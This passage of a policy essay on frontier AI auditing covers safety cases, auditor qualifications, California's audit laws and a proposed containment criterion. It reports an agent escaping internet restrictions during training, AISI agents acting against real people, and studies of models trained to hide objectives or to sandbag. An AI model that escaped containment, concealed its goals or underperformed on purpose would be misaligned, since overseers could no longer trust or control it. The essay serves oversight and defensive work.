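- A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before it leads to harm.

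An auditor can inspect the storage, trigger the alarm and time the pause. The auditor can also check whether the company observed the level of test recognition that blocks training, because that level is a number. But the guidelines let each developer set that number, and they don't cover employees' or customers' use of the finished model.

A recent event is a good example of a defeater. A safety case for training would claim that agents can't reach the internet. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models the week before, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A safety case written two weeks earlier would have contained a false claim, possibly with a lot of evidence behind it. The blogger is unsure that the guidelines would be enough,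 but thinks they would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had added safety cases to its processes. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training environment. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These steps make the internal process stricter, but the people who write, review and approve a safety case all belong to the same organisation.

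### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

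*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case should have identified the danger but was full of errors. BAE Systems had presented the work as complete although more than 40% of the hazards were still open and more than 30% had no classification. QinetiQ had failed to check the work properly. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

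An AI developer that has announced a release date and raised money on that basis has far more reason to want to find its system safe than the Nimrod team did. Its staff may also trust a model because they have used it for weeks without trouble. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the format itself encourages this bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe.

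Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Defenders of safety cases can also point out that the document made the failure easier to trace, because investigators could see which hazards were open, who had signed, and what they had assumed. If the same people had relied on a general feeling that the Nimrod was sound, it would have been no safer and the inquiry would have had less evidence to examine.

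Recording defeaters partly answers Leveson's objection, because it makes the writers look for reasons they might be wrong, but it won't help much if they list only weak ones. A developer could have a separate team use the same data to write the strongest case that the model is dangerous, and pay that team a bonus for finding a flaw that delays the release. The auditor would read both documents before meeting the people who want to launch.

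An auditor can also test whether a safety case could have failed. Its drafts will show whether the company weakened its claim as bad results came in or changed only the explanations. The case deserves very little weight if the company began it after fixing the launch date, resolved every defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) within a week and changed nothing about the model, even if each piece of evidence is genuine.

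## Who is qualified to audit in so young a field?

Finding the gaps in a safety case takes skill, and so does getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Few people can do both, and no established profession teaches both skills. Anyone writing rules for AI auditors has to define "qualified" before the field has a settled body of knowledge.

Auditors' competence, range and independence need separate checks. Competence is what one person can do, such as design a good hacking test. A team has enough range if its members can together cover everything in the audit. Auditors are independent if they can report a bad result without suffering for it.

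An audit of OpenAI after July 2026 would have needed people who could read network logs, who understood how a test's scoring can push agents towards cheating, and who could ask managers why they had missed the warning signs. A team with all these skills might still soften its report if OpenAI was its largest client.

### Why a clean record proves so little

People usually judge professionals by their years of practice, exam results and record of being right. These signs work well only if somebody knows the right answers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition becomes reliable only when events are regular enough to predict and people can learn from feedback.

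Weather forecasters get feedback every day, but an auditor who passes a model may never find out whether it was dangerous. Ten years of practice could therefore make the auditor more confident without making them more accurate.

A record without disasters is weak evidence too. Suppose that a careless auditor passes 20 models, that ten of them have a serious flaw, and that each flaw has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them does is:

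0.99^10 ≈ 90%

A perfect auditor would pass only sound models and have no disasters, but a poor auditor could have the same record. A client who sees 20 approvals and no disasters therefore learns very little about which kind of auditor it is hiring.

Examiners can test whether a candidate understands statistics, computer security and the law, but they can't easily test whether the candidate would find a hidden ability in a new model, since they may not know how to find one either.

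Auditors get better feedback in cyber security. If an auditor declares that a test environment is sealed and an agent gets out a month later, everyone can see the mistake. An auditor's track record will therefore become informative much sooner for break-ins than for biological attacks.

### Certificates, accreditation and a mirror team

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. The exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. Somebody who passes should know how to check whether AI releases had signed risk assessments, but passing doesn't show that they can get a model to demonstrate its full hacking ability.

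ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers the bodies that certify companies against the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, including what their auditors must know. A national accreditation body can then check whether a certification body meets them. This should keep out firms that sell certificates without doing the work. However, the standard applies only to audits of management systems, not to tests of models.

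Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors in tiers. For example, a new firm might qualify first for AAL-1 work, which involves a few weeks of testing with limited access, and move up after an oversight body had inspected several of its audits. But the inspectors, like everyone else, could see whether the firm kept good records but not whether it had missed something.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who wants auditors to sample real use, thinks an audit team should mirror the development team role for role. The table gives an invented example.

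| Role at the developer | Counterpart on the audit team | What the counterpart might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who trains the model | Somebody who has trained similar models | Did training reward the model for exploiting loopholes? |
| Security engineer | Penetration tester | Can an agent get from the test environment to the internet? |
| Product manager | Somebody who has launched software | Which tools will customers connect that nobody has tested? |
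| Lawyer | Lawyer with no ties to the company | Does the published safety framework match what staff do? |
| None | Biosecurity specialist | Could the model help somebody make a pathogen? |

Chiodo's rule is easy to check because anyone can compare two lists of roles. The rule also makes it harder for developers to dismiss a question as naive. But an audit team that exactly matched the developer's roles would have the same gaps in expertise, so the example adds a biosecurity specialist, whom the developer doesn't employ. A standard could require a counterpart for each important role and a specialist for each harm that the audit covers. It would still need a way to assess whether these people are competent.

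### Testing auditors on planted flaws

Under American rules, medical laboratories are tested on samples whose contents only the organiser knows, usually five at a time, three times a year. For most tests, a laboratory must get at least 80% right. Staff must handle these samples as they would a patient's, and may not send them to another laboratory.

An AI version of this proficiency testing would give auditors models with deliberately planted flaws. Marks and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to give answers that it had learned reward models (programs that score answers during training) would score highly, even when users wouldn't want those answers. For instance, the model had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't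 belong. The researchers also trained it not to disclose this behaviour.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods such as searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team, which could only send requests and read the answers, did not find it.

The experiment showed that skilled people can uncover a hidden objective. The teams differed in access as well as skill, so it did not compare them fairly. A proficiency test would have to give every team the same access and many more models.

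*AuditBench* is a 2026 benchmark of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly. Its designers compared tools for an automated investigator and found that those that worked well alone often didn't help the investigator succeed. An accreditation body should therefore test the whole audit team at work, not just inspect its software.

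Even strong teams miss some flaws. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at AISI and elsewhere could not reliably distinguish models that others had trained to underperform on purpose from models without that training. Further training on a single correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an auditor who relied on it could wrongly accuse a developer of hiding something.

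A proficiency test has to include sound models and count false alarms, since a team that called every model flawed would otherwise get full marks. It also has to be fairly large, with each planted flaw as a separate challenge, to distinguish, for example, a good team that finds 80% of the flaws from a poor team that finds 50%.

| Planted flaws in the test | Flaws needed to pass | Good teams that pass | Poor teams that pass |
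|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 68% | 5% |
| 40 | 27 | 98% | 2% |

With ten flaws, about a third of good teams would fail through bad luck. Forty flaws separate the teams well, but if each model took three days to examine, the forty flawed models alone would take 120 working days. An accreditation body could spread these models over several years, as laboratories do with their samples, and treat a firm's early results as provisional.

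### Would the same auditor find a real flaw?

Success on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones, which may be harder to find. In *AuditBench*, the automated investigator did better on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents than on those that had learned it from demonstrations. So the same auditor could score high or low depending on how the examiners trained the models.

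Auditors taking a proficiency test also expect to find something. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Auditing a model is a very different task, but auditors could also miss rare problems after examining dozens of sound models in a row with a launch date approaching.

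One remedy would be to occasionally slip a flawed model into an ordinary audit, with the developer's agreement but without telling the auditors. The organisers would reveal the planted model before anyone signed the report. They could also plant faults in records, such as an approval dated after the release it was supposed to authorise, since an audit involves more than testing models.

Examiners can plant only flaws that somebody has imagined, and firms may learn to recognise the usual ones, so the set of planted flaws has to stay private and keep changing. Even then, a high score shows only that a team can find flaws like those in the test. A low score is stronger evidence, because a team that can't find planted flaws is unlikely to find subtler natural ones, and it shouldn't audit that kind of risk.

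### California's registry

California was the first US state to regulate who may carry out AI audits. Governor Newsom signed two laws on the subject, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that a buyer hires only to measure how well a model writes attack code would probably not need to register.

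Registration does not test an auditor's competence. Auditors must list any relevant certificates they hold, but they don't have to hold any. They describe their services in up to 500 words and submit their standard operating procedure, including the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The last item could be very useful to customers if auditors cited how well they had detected deliberately planted flaws. However, auditors may redact trade secrets.

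The law requires each firm to make sure that its team collectively has the necessary skills, including any specialist expertise. This is the right test for a subject that no single person can master, but each firm decides for itself whether its team passes.

The rules on conflicts of interest are more specific:

- The auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as one by itself.
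- The auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

Stricter rules on past employment would shrink the supply of competent auditors, because many people who can test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them. A 12-month gap is a reasonable compromise. The rule on future jobs is weaker. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law does not. An auditor who hopes to work there next month therefore has a reason to be agreeable during the audit, even if nobody has mentioned a job.

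Under AB 1405, the audit report must include the scope, the results with supporting documents and, where appropriate, reasonable remedies for any faults. It must also cover whether the company followed its own safety rules, where these fall within the audit's scope. The auditor has to disclose anything within the scope that nobody assessed and any material gaps in evidence or access. Under such a rule, a team that got only four business days with a model, as SecureBio did with Astra, would have to explain what it couldn't examine in that time. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405, unlike the Illinois law, doesn't require anyone to publish it.

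Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the law's requirements for reports, independence and the team's skills. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against them, rather than the agency that runs the registry. The profession's code requires competence, but an accountancy licence is not evidence that someone can test a frontier model.

### A second, voluntary tier

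SB 813 lets the state designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines IVOs as auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use.

The state's Government Operations Agency will write the detailed criteria. It must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

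No developer has to hire an IVO. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may treat an audit done under a standard identified through the law as relevant but not conclusive. Under an early version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts in some lawsuits would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A lenient certifier could have profited by selling that protection. The enacted wording reduces that temptation, but it also gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

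The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, sets deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for the registry. A law firm's summary on Mondaq mistakenly gives both dates for the registry. The laws had allowed until January 2028 for the criteria and January 2029 for the registry. The order doesn't bring forward the date when registration becomes compulsory, so unregistered auditors can keep working until the end of 2028.

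### Do the laws ask for enough skill?

The Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed SB 813 in a letter two weeks before Newsom signed it. The trade group, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, objected that an IVO would not need a minimum amount of experience, a record of comparable work, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. The enacted law requires none of these, so the objection still applies unless the agency adds them to its criteria.

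Requiring minimum experience would favour established firms such as EY over small specialists, and experience is a poor guide to accuracy in this field. Accreditation is useful only if the test behind it is good. Of these safeguards, requiring independently validated methods would help more, and the agency could validate them by having every applicant examine models with planted flaws.

The Business Software Alliance also called the law premature because California had not decided which uses of AI need an independent audit or what the audits should examine. That objection is fair, because nobody can define "sufficient technical expertise" without knowing what an audit will cover. The group's preferred alternative is less convincing. It wants companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems, which would avoid the problem of incompetent outside auditors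 but leave those systems without outside review.

In November 2026, advisers to Newsom proposed a stricter system. CalMatters reports that it would make independent testing of AI models compulsory, require IVOs to have a licence, and let the state revoke the licences of those without enough independence or technical expertise. An auditor that loses its designation under SB 813 can still do other audits, but one that lost its licence under the proposed system could no longer do the compulsory testing.

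Under California's proposals, licensed auditors would need sufficient access to the models and would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators could then compare auditors, for example by checking whether one firm regularly misses problems that others find. The proposals have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

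The report behind these proposals deals only with catastrophic risk, but it argues that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later. The licensing process and the rules on conflicts of interest could carry over, but the expertise mostly would not. A firm good at testing for attack code may know nothing about children's mental health, so a licence should name the risks its holder may audit.

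### When the company pays its examiner

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry can't be left to "simply grade its own homework". But under both new laws, a company can still choose and pay its auditor. SB 813 allows payment at reasonable market rates and forbids any payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again.

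Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". Some of that pressure would exist even if auditors charged no fee, because they need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model.

Credit-rating agencies are the usual example of what can go wrong when a company pays for its own assessment. Since the 1970s, companies that sell bonds have generally paid for the ratings that investors rely on. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank could show a package of mortgages to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. The official *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

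The credit rating agencies' bad ratings resulted partly from how the agencies were paid and partly from poor data and flawed models. AI auditors also work with uncertain methods and have clients who can go elsewhere. Investors found out about the bad ratings within a few years, but a lenient AI auditor might never be exposed.

Developers could instead pay for audits through a common fund. If five developers each paid in $2 million a year, the fund could buy each of them an AAL-2 audit at about $1 million and have $5 million left to re-examine some of the results. The developers would still bear the cost, but no auditor would depend on pleasing any one of them. Newsom's advisers suggested that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors. They did not propose such a fund, and their proposed surcharge on audit fees would pay for CalCompute, a public computing service.

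A field experiment in Gujarat, India, provides good evidence for assigning auditors and paying them from a central pool. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from the pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

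The researchers changed several things at once and later added a bonus for accuracy, so the experiment can't show how much assignment achieved by itself. Repeat measurements of the chimney smoke may have mattered a great deal, and nobody can take those for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. AI regulators would need some other way to catch a careless or dishonest auditor, and the best one available is planting flaws for the auditor to find.

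Random assignment would also be risky when so few people have the right skills, since it could send a virologist to inspect a computer network. An official could instead draw at random from the auditors who had passed a proficiency test for the relevant risk. If only one firm had passed, the official would have no choice, and the state would need to train or attract more auditors before random assignment could help much.

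The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has tried to protect its members with a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A small evaluator can refuse bad terms more easily if its competitors have promised to refuse them too. But evaluators have an interest in conditions that make their own work easier, and a developer can still hire one that never adopted the standard. A law requiring similar conditions for every audit would stop developers from avoiding them by changing evaluators.

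### Evaluators who work inside the company

Auditors who visit for a few weeks see little of a company's daily work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture came in the same month. In his executive order, Newsom asked for advice on whether every large frontier developer should have IVOs on site.

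An evaluator embedded at OpenAI could have seen the warning signs as they appeared, before the Hugging Face intrusion, and asked the engineers what they were doing about them.

The main danger is cultural capture, a term law professor James Kwak used in 2014 for regulators coming to share an industry's outlook without being bribed. He attributed it to a sense of belonging to the same group, the industry's higher status, and personal relationships. All of these could affect an evaluator who eats lunch with the engineers every day, admires their work and believes in the company's mission. After a year, the evaluator may see nothing unusual in an alert that would alarm a newcomer.

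Bank examiners have sometimes failed to challenge the banks they oversee. In 2009 David Beim of Columbia University reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which kept examiners inside large banks. He found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up, even though the examiners had plenty of access and the banks didn't choose them.

A standard could limit each evaluator's stay at a company to about a year and have someone outside the company decide their pay and promotion. Evaluators would also need a way to report concerns directly to the regulator, without going through the managers involved. A second team that had never met the company's staff could review a sample of the evaluators' conclusions.

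An oversight body may be able to measure capture by planting similar faults in an evaluator's first month and again a year later, then comparing how many the evaluator reported. A fall from eight out of ten to four would be a reason to replace the evaluator, whether the cause was friendship or boredom. The body should count the faults reported to the regulator, because a captured evaluator may notice a fault and choose not to mention it. California could also restore the 12-month ban on joining the audited company that it dropped from AB 1405, since embedded evaluators will get more job offers than most.

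## Who should write the standards, and how should they change?

Even a skilled and independent auditor has to apply somebody's criteria, and for frontier AI most of these come from the companies being audited. Possible alternatives differ in who decides what counts as a pass, who can punish a failure, and how quickly anyone can replace a criterion that no longer works.

Several organisations can split this work. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare auditing in nine high-risk fields and separate three jobs: developing the audit's methods and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging it. American nuclear plants, for example, help to develop their own cyber security audits, as do public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies and the plants' staff collect the evidence, but only public bodies judge it.

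### Developers' shared practice

Frontier developers already have similar rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies. When METR first compared such policies in August 2024, every one it studied used capability thresholds. The industry also shares testing methods. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which it calls a snapshot of current practices.

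The main advantage of letting developers write the standards is speed. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) observes that formal risk management standards have better-developed terms and practices, because fields such as aviation have used them for years. But the formal standards for AI predate today's general-purpose models, and standards bodies update them less regularly than developers update their own policies.

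A company that writes its own rules can tighten them within days of an accident, but it can loosen them just as fast because no outsider has to agree. Companies can also ignore their promises. Of twenty that had agreed to publish a safety policy, eight still hadn't by December 2025. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the best technical expertise is inside the companies, but its minimum condition is that they don't set the standards alone. RAND, a research organisation, describes a stricter form of self-regulation for AI security, in which an industry consortium certifies the firms that comply. The consortium's members might hesitate to expel a rival for a fault they share.

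### Government goals and licensed private bodies

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments set safety outcomes and license private bodies to make sure developers achieve them. Suppose a government requires that AI agents almost never escape a test environment. One licensed body might hire human hackers to attack the environment, while another uses AI. If the AI finds more holes, other bodies can copy the method. A body whose clients kept missing the requirement would lose its licence.

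Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, supports a version in which developers volunteer for certification and get some protection from lawsuits. The policy researcher Keller Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Freedman thinks this would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Elected officials would set the required level of safety. Specialists would decide how to measure it and could replace a test without waiting for a legislature.

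Scholl doubts that facts can be kept apart from politics in this way, since people fight politically over vaccines even though they are safe. A bigger worry is that auditors will compete for clients by being quick, cheap and undemanding, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008. Customers may not stop them. Building buyers want strict fire codes because their own buildings could burn, but most of the harm from an AI catastrophe may fall on people other than the buyer. Penalties don't always deter auditors either. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

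Scholl also objects that assigning auditors at random would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. That is true if auditors can compete only for clients, but they could compete for assignments if an official gave more work to those who find the most planted flaws.

A harder problem is that the government has to be able to measure the outcome. It can count escapes from test environments, so it will find out if a licensed body keeps approving insecure ones. But it can't count AI-assisted pandemics until they happen, and by then withdrawing a licence would be pointless. For biological misuse, the government would have to use another proxy in place of the outcome, which means it would be choosing tests again.

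### A permanent standards board

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent body to keep rewriting audit methods, arguing that a standard written today is unlikely to be good enough in a year. Within a year, for example, ChatGPT went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then gained the ability to read and create images. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT linked several copies of a model to carry out multi-step plans. No internal audit had tested for that use because nobody had foreseen it.

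The board would cover a company's development process and safety culture as well as its finished models, and it would consult people harmed by AI systems. Manheim and colleagues call creating standards without such a board "actively harmful" because it produces many inconsistent rules that soon go out of date. They are right about the speed of change, but their conclusion is too strong. A board also has to publish rules that stay the same long enough for an auditor to use them, and an imperfect rule can be better than none in the meantime.

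The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor's failures became public. The PCAOB writes the standards for audits of listed companies, inspects audit firms, and can fine them or bar them from doing these audits. A similar body for AI audits could use its inspections to find criteria that auditors interpret differently, then rewrite them. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, must approve the PCAOB's new standards, which takes time.

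### Direct testing by public bodies

Governments can also test models themselves. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more auditing where the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and a few companies dominate the market. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security, under public oversight. Public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this work.

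Their study describes who does what in nine fields but doesn't measure which arrangement works best, so the pattern doesn't prove that public testing is safer. AISI's own agents acted against real people during a test in 2026, so public testers can make the same mistakes as companies.

They also need permission to access models, which AISI gets before release under voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Britain later got access to the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the minister responsible admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology can't count on any arrangement to last.

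The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Design | Who decides | Who enforces | How fast a criterion can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' shared practice | The companies | Nobody, unless a law or contract makes the promises binding | Days |
| Government goals, licensed private bodies | The government sets outcomes; the licensed bodies choose tests | The licensed bodies, which can lose their licences | Weeks for a test; a year or more for an outcome |
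| Standards board | The board, after consultation | The board disciplines auditors; a regulator deals with developers | Months |
| Direct public testing | The public body | The government, if it has the legal power | Weeks, if the body has the staff and access |

A country could combine them. The government would set the outcomes, a board would write and revise the tests, and licensed firms would do the routine work. Public testers would handle anything that could help someone build a weapon. The board matters most because, without it, the licensed firms would choose the tests that others use to judge their work.

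### Too early or too late?

A standard-setter who acts early may pick a bad measure. Once a law names a test, companies train staff and build software for it, which gives them reasons to resist a better one. The Business Software Alliance called California's auditor law, SB 813, premature, warning that the state could favour particular methods and benchmarks before the field had matured. The group wanted governments to support international standards instead, and welcomed the removal of provisions under which California would have written its own minimum safety standards.

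International standards let a company meet one set of rules in many countries, but they often take about three years to write. AISI has found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone doubles every few months. If it doubles every four months, three years brings nine doublings:

2^9 = 512

A test designed around one-hour tasks would come into use when models could do tasks 512 times as long. The trend may well slow, but even with one doubling a year, models could do tasks eight times as long by then.

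Waiting also has drawbacks that the Business Software Alliance mostly ignores. Without a public criterion, auditors use the developer's own, as they will in Illinois. People often discover what is wrong with a measure only by using it, when two auditors disagree or a sound model fails.

So provisional standards are the better choice, as long as they are actually revised or replaced. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the accounting profession's existing audit standards as "interim" standards, and many were still in force nearly twenty years later.

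How early to act also depends on the measure. Requiring a developer to close unknown routes out of a test environment is a small burden, and few people would regret it later. A pass mark for how much a model may help a novice biologist is much easier to get wrong. The standard-setter could first publish that measure and require auditors to report results for a year without failing anyone, to learn how much ordinary models vary before setting the pass mark.

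### Rules for changing the rules

A standard can include the conditions for its own revision, the simplest of which is an expiry date. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal law that would end the whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years may suit a law, but a single test needs a limit closer to one year. An audit finding can lapse without a replacement, but if a criterion does, every audit that depends on it is incomplete. The old criterion should therefore stay in force for a short, fixed period, with a warning on each report, while the board finishes the new one.

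ARI would also forbid standards from falling below a level already set. This protects them from lobbying, but it could preserve a bad test. Suppose a standard requires models to refuse 95% of 500 harmful requests, and developers have trained their models on those requests. The board writes harder requests, of which even well-protected models refuse only 80%. If the rule applied to the score, the board couldn't lower the required score to use them, so the rule should apply to the level of protection the score is meant to measure.

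Some revisions shouldn't wait for the expiry date. A new capability could trigger one, for instance when models first complete a type of attack that the tests leave out. A new testing method could also trigger one. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power in a test changes the measured capability and even how fast frontier models seem to improve, so a pass mark that a board set under the old limit might be far too lenient.

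Incidents should trigger a compulsory review, and the definition of an incident matters. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so it might not have covered the breach, which began inside a test. UA.News reports that California's advisers want the state's emergency office to investigate and update its safety guidance after every emergency shutdown order. Such orders should be very rare, so a review rule also needs to include smaller incidents and near misses.

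Finally, the board has to retire tests that no longer distinguish between models. For example, the success rate on AISI's Zero Energy network no longer distinguishes between the two Astra models, but the time and cost of a run still do, so the board could keep the test for a while and score those instead.

A test that developers have gamed is harder to spot. A board can check for gaming by writing new questions of the same difficulty. If a model gets 95 of 100 old questions right but only 70 of 100 new ones, the gap is 25 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 35. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the old questions have probably leaked into training. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST,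 NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Whenever a board replaces a test, it should run the old and new versions on the same models for a few months so that it can tell whether a change in scores came from the models or the test.

### Turning the July escape into a criterion

If a standard from early 2026 had said, "Developers shall isolate test environments from the internet," OpenAI might have passed, because it had controls meant to do that. The July intrusion showed that a criterion also has to cover contact between agents and the response to warning signs.

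The people revising that standard could borrow terms from ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on 16 October 2026. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking don't count as uninstructed. That exclusion makes sense for judging whether the agent misbehaved, but a containment criterion should count every escape, because containment has to work regardless of who instructed the agent.

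With illustrative numbers, the new criterion might read:

1. Coverage: It applies to every training run or test in which agents with reduced safeguards can run code, including unreleased models.
2. Routes: The auditor finds every connection out of the environment and compares them with the developer's list of permitted ones. One unlisted connection is a failure.
3. Escape test: The developer's strongest model makes 3,000 attempts to get out or to contact agents in other runs. It works in a copy of the environment where every exit leads to a simulated internet. One success is a failure.
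4. Alarm test: The auditor stages 60 harmless imitation escapes without warning, some of them at night. The monitor must pause the run within five minutes each time, and a named person must record what they did about it within a day.
5. Review: The criterion expires on 19 October 2027. The board reviews it sooner if agents escape from any developer's environment, or if a new model solves half of a private set of escape problems.

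The simulated internet is consistent with the agencies' advice, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, to use AI systems for such attacks only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. The agencies also suggest placing "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it shouldn't, which the auditor could use to detect an escape.

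The alarm test may look like an extra, but the numbers make it necessary. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean attempts support an escape rate below 0.1% per attempt. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents in the July evaluation made one independent attempt at that rate, the chance of at least one escape would be:

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

Real escape attempts aren't independent, because an agent that finds a security hole can tell the others. A test in which no agent escapes is therefore not enough to meet the criterion, and the monitor must also catch any escapes that occur. Sixty successful pauses in sixty staged escapes support a miss rate below about 5% for similar escapes.

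The review date comes from a rule the board would have set in advance, under which it issues a provisional criterion within 90 days of disclosure and the criterion expires a year later. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, so the criterion would be due by 19 October. That pace is realistic, because the agencies published their practices after 87 days.

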